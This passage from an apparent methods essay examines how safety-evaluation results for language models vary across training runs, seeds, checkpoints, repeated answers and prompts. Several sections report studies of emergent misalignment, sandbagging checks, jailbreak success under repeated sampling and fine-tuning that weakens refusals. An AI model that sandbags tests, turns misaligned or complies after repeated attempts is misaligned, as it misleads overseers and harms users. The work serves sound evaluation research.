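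The two exceptions among the Pythia runs both had 410 million parameters. Their loss jumped suddenly during training, and they finished with unusually low accuracy. Two failures in ten runs at that size are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The batch formulas assume that batch averages follow a bell curve, which poorly describes a process that usually works but occasionally goes badly wrong. A developer would probably notice a jump in loss and discard the run. The relevant population would then be the runs that a developer accepts, and anyone sampling it would have to screen the test runs in the same way.

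### Seeds in post-training and fine-tuning

The post-training seed had a small effect in the 150-model study, but it changed only the order of the examples, and every model learned from the same fixed answers. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning, in which randomly sampled answers can make runs differ more. Commercial post-training may therefore vary more than these results suggest.

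Earlier experiments with BERT-type models support this. Chang and colleagues note that in those experiments, changing the fine-tuning seed affected individual predictions more than changing the pretraining seed did. One likely reason is that fine-tuning BERT for a task usually adds a classifier with random initial weights, whereas the safety training in the 150-model study added no new weights.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, and the extent depends partly on the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two open models on two ordinary instruction datasets with no safety-related questions. They repeated each pairing of model and dataset with five seeds, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that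 a model fulfilled.

Fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in every combination, regardless of the seed, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The widest of the 20 ranges came from a Llama model with one billion parameters, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. That nine-point range probably exaggerates the effect of the seed, both because it was the widest and because Fraser and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, which adds random variation between runs. With 440 independent answers per run, sampling alone would give five equally harmful models an average range of up to 4.6 points. The runs still differed at a temperature of zero, where only the seed varied.

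*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) compared two seeds when fine-tuning a larger model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse requests for political manipulation. The comparison covered three mixtures of data and was repeated after each of up to 12 passes through the data. The seeds never differed by more than 4.1 percentage points in how often the model refused harmful political prompts, but they differed by up to 8.0 points, or 20 of the 250 test prompts, in how often it wrongly refused harmless ones. Changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the seed. Adding harmless counterparts of harmful prompts cut wrongful refusals on a separate test from 33% to 4%.

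The largest models with published seed comparisons come from research on emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and separately on secure code, with two seeds each. A judge model scored their completions of 240 prompts for alignment from 0 to 10. The table lists the five models with a statistically significant effect for at least one seed. The effect is the score after training on secure code minus the score after training on insecure code, so higher figures mean more misalignment.

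| Model | Parameters (billions) | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

A researcher would have reported two susceptible models using only seed 100 and five using only seed 200. The significance threshold partly explains this gap, since both seeds gave positive effects in all five models. Pooling the five differences gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between seeds, which includes noise in the scores and the randomness of both fine-tuning runs behind each effect. Schreiber and Goldstein show that fine-tuning results can still vary noticeably between seeds at 671 billion parameters, but each of their models comes from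 one pretraining run, so their data don't measure variation between pretraining runs.

Tests with few questions can exaggerate differences between training runs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning runs with different learning-rate schedules, looking for cases where one run fitted the harmful training data better than another yet scored as better aligned. On a set of 24 questions commonly used in this research, the largest such lead in alignment score was 16 to 17 points out of 100, even with 100 answers per question. On sets of 200 or more questions, it was at most 2 to 5 points. The study did not vary the seed, but the same caution applies to seeds, because more answers to the same few questions cannot remove the part of a difference that comes from how those questions happen to suit each run.

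### Pretraining runs as batches

Pretraining runs clearly meet one of the four conditions that make a batch the right unit, which is that members of a batch share a shift. Every model built on a run inherits its peculiarities, and these survive post-training well enough to identify the run from 50 prompts. The shift makes a model more likely to comply with some prompts and less likely to comply with others, so it is large for a single prompt and smaller for an average over prompts. A developer therefore needs a separate between-run variance for each behavior, just as an engineer whose batches were stronger in tension but weaker in compression would compute a separate basis value for each property.

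The condition that the process be stable holds in research collections such as DataDecide, where the recipe is fixed by design, but seldom for commercial developers, who change their recipes between models.

Future use will involve a new pretraining run only if the claim is about a successor model with its own pretraining. If the developer keeps updating the same pretrained checkpoint, the pretraining run stays fixed.

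The last condition, that somebody can test several runs, is the hardest to meet. Three runs per recipe were feasible at one billion parameters, but for the largest models a developer may have only one. Evidence from small models can suggest how much runs vary, but the developer would have to extrapolate it to models several hundred times larger.

### Post-training runs as batches

Post-training runs fit the batch model better in one respect. In the 150-model study, a new post-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in average compliance but left the pattern across prompts almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.984. The new seed mostly raised or lowered a model's compliance on all prompts together, as the term b does in the handbook's formula. The effect may be less simple when post-training uses reinforcement learning.

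A developer can also keep the training process stable by repeating the same post-training on the same pretrained checkpoint. Updates to a commercial product usually change the post-training data, and earlier runs are then only a rough guide to the updated model's behavior.

New post-training runs are common. A developer may release several versions built on one pretrained model, and when the weights are public, other organizations fine-tune them. For a claim about such versions, the pretraining run is a fixed effect and the post-training runs are a random effect, so the variance between pretraining runs is left out of the calculation. But if the organizations use different data, their models do not come from a single recipe, and repeating one fine-tuning job with new seeds would miss most of the variation among them.

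Testing several post-training runs also takes much less compute than testing several pretraining runs. Post-training one of the one-billion-parameter models took about 30 GPU-hours, and one more pretraining run would take as much compute as about 25 post-training runs. Those 25 runs, if they all started from one pretrained model, would count as fewer than two independently trained models for a claim about the whole recipe, but all 25 would count in full for a claim about further post-training of that pretrained model.

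## Checkpoints as the population

A developer who cannot afford a second pretraining run can still test twenty checkpoints from the first without any extra training. For five of their BERT runs, Sellam and colleagues released 28 intermediate checkpoints in addition to the final model. The resulting 29 models per run would be enough for a B-basis value if they were independent draws. If checkpoints could replace runs, a single run would support a claim about the whole recipe, but Sellam and colleagues published the checkpoints for research on how models learn, and their resampling method draws whole runs rather than individual checkpoints.

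### What checkpoints share

In materials testing, the nearest equivalent to the checkpoints from one training run is a set of panels from one batch. The panels share raw material, much as the checkpoints share their initial weights and most of their training text. But a manufacturer makes each panel separately, whereas each checkpoint is the previous one with more training. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten seven-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each and saved a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens, so the last two checkpoints of each run shared 95% of their training text.

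The score of checkpoint c in run r can be split into three parts:

y(r, c) = m(c) + a(r) + w(r, c)

The trend m(c) is the average score of the recipe's runs at that stage of training. The term a(r) is the run's lasting departure from that average, like the batch effect b, and w(r, c) is a temporary fluctuation. Every checkpoint of a run has the same a(r), so it cancels out of any comparison between them. Testing more checkpoints from one run therefore never shows how large a(r) tends to be.

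The trend also means checkpoints are not exchangeable. Madaan and colleagues measured it with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if scores rise at every checkpoint and averages 0 if scores are unrelated to checkpoint order. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the correlation was 0.99, so only about one of the 210 pairs of checkpoints in a run was out of order. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was 0.09, and the checkpoints looked exchangeable because the models were still guessing at the end of training.

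An evaluator can reduce the trend by using only late checkpoints, but some of it may remain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), on tools for interpreting a model's internal activity, warns that variation between late checkpoints of one training run still includes real improvement on some measures.

Fluctuations may also last from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose that the fluctuations of neighboring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8, and that the correlation is multiplied by 0.8 again with each further step. The average of 30 checkpoints is only about as precise as the average of four independent ones.

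Checkpoints are more useful when there are several runs. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compares eight Pythia runs at each of ten checkpoints and pools the ten variances. Comparing runs at the same checkpoint removes the trend over training. The formula treats the 80 models as providing 70 degrees of freedom, but a run that is ahead at one checkpoint is probably still ahead at the next. If so, the data are closer to eight observations of a(r) than to 80.

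### Checkpoint noise as a substitute for variation between runs

Checkpoints from one run could replace separate runs if they differed from each other about as much as separate runs do. The composites handbook sets the same condition for replacing batches with panels.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, come closest to testing it. At the Allen Institute for AI, they trained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. For each benchmark, they compared how much scores varied among a run's final checkpoints (checkpoint noise) with how much they varied between runs. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also tended to vary more between runs. Checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from initial weights, and 86% in noise from data order. Heineman and colleagues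 therefore use checkpoint noise to estimate how noisy a benchmark is, which takes little compute.

The correlation is good evidence for their purpose, which is choosing benchmarks that give reliable comparisons during development. It is weaker evidence for a statistical bound, which depends on the size of the variation between runs. If runs varied three times as much as checkpoints on every benchmark, the two kinds of noise would be perfectly correlated, but a bound based on checkpoint noise would still be far too tight. Some of the correlation may also come from the number of questions in each benchmark, because every kind of noise is large when there are few questions, as in the programming test HumanEval, which has only 164. The benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and code, so the result may not extend to refusals, where Chang and colleagues found that each pretraining run leaves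 a distinctive pattern.

Checkpoint noise is harder to estimate than it appears. Heineman and colleagues found that 20 checkpoints usually gave a standard deviation within 20% of the one from 30. But they drew the 20 from those same 30, which made the 30 the whole population. Twenty independent draws from an unlimited normal population would give a standard deviation within 20% of the true value only about 78% of the time.

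*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as strings of brackets, makes later pretraining more effective. The experiment was run on a three-billion-parameter model with three seeds, and the results were averaged over six checkpoints from the second half of training. The warm-up raised the average score on ten tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the three seeds, while the standard deviation of the gain between checkpoints of one run was 0.5 points.

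If the six checkpoints were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.2 points, so fluctuations alone could explain the differences between seeds. But with only three seeds, the true standard deviation between seeds could still be as high as about 0.5 points. The measured quantity is also a difference between two runs with the same seed, so any effect the seed has on both runs cancels out. The experiment supports using checkpoint noise to judge this gain, but it does not show that a(r) is small for a single model's score.

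The same study shows that a single checkpoint can be misleading. On BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the warm-up's effect at the final checkpoint with its average effect over six checkpoints. The two had opposite signs in six of 12 combinations of model size and training data. In one case, the warm-up raised the score by 2.9 points at the final checkpoint but lowered it by 0.3 points on average. In a longer run, the BLiMP score fell from 79.5% to 64.4% between 84 and 100 billion tokens, while the average on the ten other tasks rose from 56.8% to 59.1%.

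Averaging over checkpoints reduces this problem. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would be better for a larger model, averaging the scores of late checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on a 30-task average. Averaging reduces w but leaves a(r) unchanged. Heineman and colleagues note that it removes only one of many sources of noise.

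### Similar checkpoints can respond differently to training

Two checkpoints may pass the same tests and still change differently with further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started six branches from one partly trained checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter model. Each branch trained on 500 million more tokens, equal to about 1% of the text the model had already seen. One branch used ordinary web text, while another used safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then received identical instruction training, including examples of refusals.

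At that point the branches scored within about one percentage point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then trained every branch on the same pairs of answers using direct preference optimization. This method makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The web-text branch's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points, and the safety-text branch's fell by 24.0. The 8.2-point gap had a standard deviation of 0.9 points over three seeds.

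The gap also appeared with reinforcement learning on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned to answer about 59% of the problems correctly, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in one and 6.1 in the other.

The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two branches on the same filtered web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. Preference training lowered refusal by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first. A drawback of the protection was that the safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests.

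These branches differed by design, so the 8-point gap does not measure the random variation between neighboring checkpoints, which usually train on different samples of the same mixture of text. The difference between branches also shrank as the last 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training, from 9.1 points when they equaled 1% of earlier training to 3.0 at 0.1% and about 0.5 at 0.01%. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds.

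The experiment is most relevant when the data mixture changes late in pretraining. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, modern pretraining often ends with shorter stages that give more weight to carefully selected text. A developer who post-trains checkpoints from before and after such a change cannot assume that equal test scores before post-training will lead to equal behavior afterward.

### Choosing which checkpoint to release

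A checkpoint chosen for its test scores can look much better than it is. Suppose the last 20 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 1%. The developer tests each on a fresh set of 1,000 prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures. On average, a checkpoint fails on 10 prompts, but the best of the 20 fails on only 4.6, which makes its apparent failure rate 0.46%.

A 95% upper bound calculated from the best-scoring checkpoint's result would be wrong far more than 5% of the time. The bound falls below the true rate of 1% when a checkpoint fails on four or fewer of 1,000 prompts, which happens 3% of the time for a checkpoint chosen at random but 44% of the time for the best of 20. The bias would be smaller if all the checkpoints received the same prompts, because neighboring checkpoints probably fail on many of the same ones.

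If the checkpoints really differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Let τ² be the variance of their true scores and ε² the variance of the test error. If both follow bell curves, the share of the winner's apparent lead that comes from luck is on average

ε² / (τ² + ε²)

In the example τ is zero, so the lead is entirely luck. The developer can remove this bias by retesting the chosen checkpoint on prompts that weren't used to choose it. The new result supports a bound for that checkpoint only, since the rejected ones may be worse.

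In *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026), which models nerve cells rather than language, the researchers ran one stage of training four times and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run. The checkpoint they released ranked second of the four in validation and last on a test that imitated deployment, although the differences were small. They did not replace it, because choosing another after seeing the test results would have made the test part of the selection.

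### Snapshots in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Some of these tests use snapshots taken before training ends. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. To find out whether the model was refusing tasks or deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) in tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and another variant of the model.

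A pooled sample like this describes the mixture of models that supplied it. Suppose each of the four had supplied 250 transcripts and the grader had found no sandbagging. The upper bound on the mixture's average rate would be 0.3%, but the bound for the final snapshot, based on its own 250 transcripts, would be 1.2%. Applying the lower figure to the released model requires assuming that it sandbags no more often than the four models do on average.

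How well a snapshot's result carries over to the released model depends on what changes between them. Capabilities usually grow during training, so an early snapshot's failure at a dangerous task is weak evidence that the final model will fail too. An early success is a better reason for caution. Refusal rates can rise or fall. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, a test just before preference training would have overstated the final models' refusal rates by 24 to 32 percentage points in the two main branches. If the developer also tests the released model, earlier snapshots can help show a trend, but the bound should come from the released model's results.

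### Successive versions of a product

Released versions of a product are trained with different recipes, so they are not a longer series of checkpoints, though they may look like one. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's coding tool, but also refused more harmless ones. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

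Test results from one version can also influence the next. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected the problem by changing the standing instructions on its website, and began working to address it in the training of future models. If versions were random draws from one recipe, earlier results would not affect later versions in this way.

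A version is therefore closer to a fixed effect, like the number of plies in a composite, and needs its own bound. The standard deviation among past versions mostly measures how much the developer changed the recipe, and is weak evidence of how much the next change will matter.

### Checkpoints as batches

Checkpoints clearly meet one of the four conditions that make a batch the right unit, which is that somebody can test several. They also meet the shared-shift condition to some extent, because all answers from a checkpoint come from the same weights and share its temporary fluctuation.

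The process that produces checkpoints is rarely stable. Scores rise through most of training, and the procedure may still change late in training, after scores stop showing an obvious trend. Yamaguchi and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, during the last tenth of training. Only the last of the six checkpoints they averaged came after that reduction.

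Users seldom receive new checkpoints drawn at random, because the developer chooses which one to release. An exception would be a service that automatically installs the latest checkpoint from a continuing training run every week. Scores from past weeks could then support a claim about next week's checkpoint if they showed no trend and the training mixture stayed the same. The pretraining run would still be a fixed effect, so the claim would not extend to a model from another run.

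## Repeated answers to the same prompt as the population

A tester can sample as many answers from a single checkpoint as they can grade. In the notation Y(r, c, q, a), repeated sampling fixes the run r, the checkpoint c and the prompt q, and varies only the answer a. The population is then every answer that checkpoint could give to that prompt.

### Temperature

The model calculates a score zᵢ for each possible next token i, and the temperature T determines how the program turns these scores into probabilities:

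pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a token that begins a refusal has a probability of 90% and one that begins a helpful answer has 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the refusal token's probability rises to 98.8%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so one improbable draw near the start can change the whole answer.

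### Variation at temperature zero

The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports a test that sent each prompt ten times to two commercial models at temperature zero. The repeated answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests. A server handles several users' requests at once, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chips add numbers, which affects rounding as it does in training. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. The same group of requests would produce the same answers again, but a user can't control how busy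 the server is.

The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave New York City. When the lab rewrote the calculation so that the order of addition no longer depended on how many requests were processed together, all 1,000 responses were identical. The rewritten software took 42 seconds on a test job that took the standard version 26.

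These numerical effects seem to have little effect on average refusal rates. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found no overall effect of grouping on safety, in a test that could detect differences of about 4.7 percentage points. A few individual answers did change, more often from safe to unsafe than the reverse. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical effects hardly alter token probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significantly alter those between 0.2 and 0.8. Answers are therefore most exposed to these effects when the model is close to undecided.

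### How much extra answers help

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random, collects K answers to each and averages the grades. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of that average, which can be written as

Var(average) = (V_between + V_within/K) / n

V_between is the variance of failure rates across prompts. V_within is the variance among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. For a prompt with failure rate p, the variance among answers is p(1 − p).

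For example, suppose a model fails 20% of the time on one prompt in twenty and never fails on the others. Its average failure rate is 1%, V_between is 0.0019 and V_within is 0.0080.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.10 |

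Increasing the number of answers per prompt, K, from one to ten halves the standard error, but increasing it from ten to 100 barely changes it. Extra answers reduce only the within-prompt term, V_within/K, and by then nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts. Ten thousand answers therefore give a more precise estimate when each comes from a new prompt.

Treating ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts as 10,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.10 points, when the correct figure is 0.16. Miller warns against this kind of pooling. Under the composites handbook's planning rule, with prompts in place of batches, the 10,000 answers are equivalent to about 3,700 independent ones.

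Extra answers are more valuable if the claim concerns only the 1,000 prompts tested. V_between then drops out, and with ten answers per prompt the standard error is 0.09 points and keeps falling as K grows. Extra answers also help when comparing two models on the same prompts, because the same prompts tend to be hard for both models and much of the variation between prompts cancels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation among answers usually contributed more to the uncertainty than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half that due to the answers.

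Lowering the temperature can reduce the variation between answers without drawing more of them, but it also changes the quantity being measured. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions that a model answers in one token. If the model's chance of being right is spread evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1 at a temperature of 1, it averages 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, and its average is 75%. Similarly, a model that begins a harmful answer 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 might never do so at temperature zero. A test at zero would then miss this risk if the product runs at 1.

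### Refusals that flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often repeated answers to the same harmful request receive different labels. It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received 876 requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, at four temperatures and with five sampling seeds. Another model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

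A prompt flips if its answers do not all get the same label. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of prompts flipped among the five answers at temperature 0, and 19.4% flipped at temperature 1. Five answers are too few to find every unstable prompt. If a model does not refuse a prompt 10% of the time, it will still refuse five times in a row with probability 59%.

Some of the flips come from the labeling. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers at temperature zero, but the judge labeled those answers inconsistently for nine of the prompts. Separating partial compliance from refusal also adds flips. Across all 20 answers per prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped with three labels, compared with 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

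Larsen also asked how often a single answer would mislead a tester. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of one answer drawn from any of the temperatures differed from the majority label of the 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts. With the temperature fixed and the majority taken over five answers, the figure was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. The majority label is a reasonable standard for a model's usual behavior, but a poor one for rare failures. If a model complies in three of 20 answers, the majority label is still "refusal," and a tester who sees one refusal is counted as correct.

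### When the variation is noise

When a claim is about an average failure rate, variation among answers to the same prompt only makes the rate harder to estimate, so it can be treated as measurement noise and averaged out. If a service gives a million answers with an average failure rate of 0.1%, the expected number of failures is 1,000, however they are spread over prompts.

Variation between answers to the same prompt is the behavior of interest when someone relies on a model to handle the same task safely every time, or when a user can keep asking until the model stops refusing. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI agents five attempts at each of 110 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's poor performance without revealing its purpose on a shared calendar. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 for 37.3%,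 Gemini 3.8 Flash for 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 9.1%. These rates are lower than they would be for typical office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that an earlier model usually failed.

DeepSeek was safe in at least one of five attempts on 51.8% of tasks, and Gemini on 46.4%. But DeepSeek was inconsistent on 43% of tasks and Gemini on 23%, so Gemini was safe in all five attempts more often. An employer who delegates a task every week would care about the rate for all five attempts.

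### The chance of at least one failure

If a model fails on a prompt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in m attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If the probability p that a model complies with a prompt on any one attempt is 0.1%, the chance that it complies at least once is 1.0% in ten attempts, 9.5% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. These figures assume independent attempts, so each attempt must start a new conversation. In a continuing conversation, the model's input also includes its earlier refusals, which may change p.

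*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people confuse the chance of at least one success in several answers with p, the chance that a single answer succeeds. A published comparison of two ways to defeat a model's refusals gave success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 answers per request, and the other had one. With 392 answers, a 1% success probability per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

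Putting an average p into the formula gives the wrong result when p differs between prompts. The average failure rate is 1% in every row of the next table.

| How failures are spread over prompts | At least one failure in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| Half fail 2% of the time, the rest never | 9.1% | 43.4% |
| One in 20 fails 20% of the time, the rest never | 4.5% | 5.0% |
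| One in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Only the first failure on a prompt counts toward these figures. When a few prompts produce most of the failures, most failures are repeats on prompts that have already failed, so the average p overstates the share of prompts that will fail at least once. But it understates the risk on the vulnerable prompts. In the third row, someone who sends one of those prompts ten times has an 89% chance of seeing a failure.

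The same problem arises in reverse when someone estimates p from repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test with 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests, in which about 42% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The average p would be about 0.5% if every request had the same p, but 42% if that share of the requests always produced a harmful answer and the rest never did. The paper correctly notes that its result does not estimate the probability that a single answer is harmful.

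A better calculation uses the whole distribution of p. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large m, the share of prompts with at least one failure is then approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × m^(−α)

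Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values the researchers use in a simulation, the average p is 9.1% and about 74% of prompts fail at least once in 100 attempts. If every prompt had the average p, more than 99.9% would fail at least once. In tests on real models, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the result of 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

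The exponent α depends on how many prompts have a p close to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the chance of avoiding failure falls exponentially with more attempts on any single prompt, but can fall much more slowly when averaged across prompts, because a few have a very small p. Those prompts are the hardest to measure, since ten answers without a failure show with 95% confidence only that p is below 26%, and it takes about 3,000 failure-free answers to show that p is below 0.1%.

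Temperature can change the success rate over repeated attempts even when it hardly changes the rate for single attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama 2 models 49 times per request. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature because more requests went from an almost zero chance of success per answer to a small positive one.

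### Repeated answers as batches

Repeated answers easily meet two of the four conditions that make a batch the right unit. They are plentiful, and future use will draw new ones.

Repeated answers to the same prompt come from a stable process if the weights, the temperature and the rest of the service stay the same. A tester who reaches a model over the internet may be unable to check this. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sent 398 requests for risky biological information to 52 models, ten times each, and repeated the test on four of them weeks later. The refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 points for Grok 4.20, and stayed the same for Claude Opus 4.8. Sampling randomness cannot explain these changes, because with 3,980 answers per test the standard error of each rate would be at most 0.8 points. For Gemini,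 filters in the surrounding service accounted for none of the refusals in the first test and almost all of them in the second. Answers from the first test were therefore not exchangeable with later ones, even though the product had the same name.

Repeated answers don't meet the remaining condition, that a batch shifts all its specimens together. An answer is a single result with nothing grouped under it, so it corresponds to a specimen. The model is the batch, because any peculiarity in its weights affects every answer. A million answers can be used to measure one model's failure rate on a prompt very precisely, but they can't be used to estimate how much that rate varies between training runs. To measure that variation, Chang and colleagues had to train 150 models.

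## Prompts as the population

Most claims about a model cover many prompts, and even a million answers to one prompt provide almost no evidence about the model's failure rate on others. A bound could apply to the test prompts themselves, to the wider set they came from, or to the prompts the model will receive in use.

In the opening example, a tester found no failures on 1,000 prompts and stated a bound of 0.3%. If the tester drew those prompts at random from a larger set, the bound holds for that set. It holds for the prompts the model receives in use only if they cause failures no more often than prompts in that set. If the claim concerns only the 1,000 test prompts, the model might still answer them differently on another attempt, and that is the only remaining uncertainty.

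### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

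Suppose a model always answers 140 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and always gets the other 60 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70% on every run. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, 70% has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 64% to 76%. A second, equally consistent model that scores 73% is certainly better on this benchmark. But if it beats the first model on 16 questions and loses on 10, its 3-point lead has a standard error of 2.5 points, and a new set of similar questions could easily reverse the order.

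Keller and colleagues tested 22 commercial models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The result is a valid standard error for generalized accuracy but is larger than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

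Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model as an alternative. In a simple version, the probability pᵢⱼ that model i answers question j correctly satisfies

log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = aᵢ − dⱼ

Here aᵢ is the model's ability and dⱼ is the question's difficulty. Difficulty is a random effect, like the batch effect b in the composites handbook, so the analyst treats the benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population that includes questions nobody has written. To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages pᵢⱼ over the whole distribution of difficulties. On the 22 models, this method gave about the same accuracies as simple averages but narrower intervals. It requires additional assumptions, only some of which the analyst can check.

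The method also separates variation between questions from variation among answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables of data) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid), two parts of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The models answered each penguin question more consistently, but the penguin questions differed more in difficulty. With one answer per question, the same number of questions from either part would give an equally precise estimate, because the variance of a single pass or fail depends only on the average (0.83 × 0.17, or 0.14). Repeated answers would improve the estimate more on Formal Fallacies, where more of the variance comes from differences among answers to the same question.

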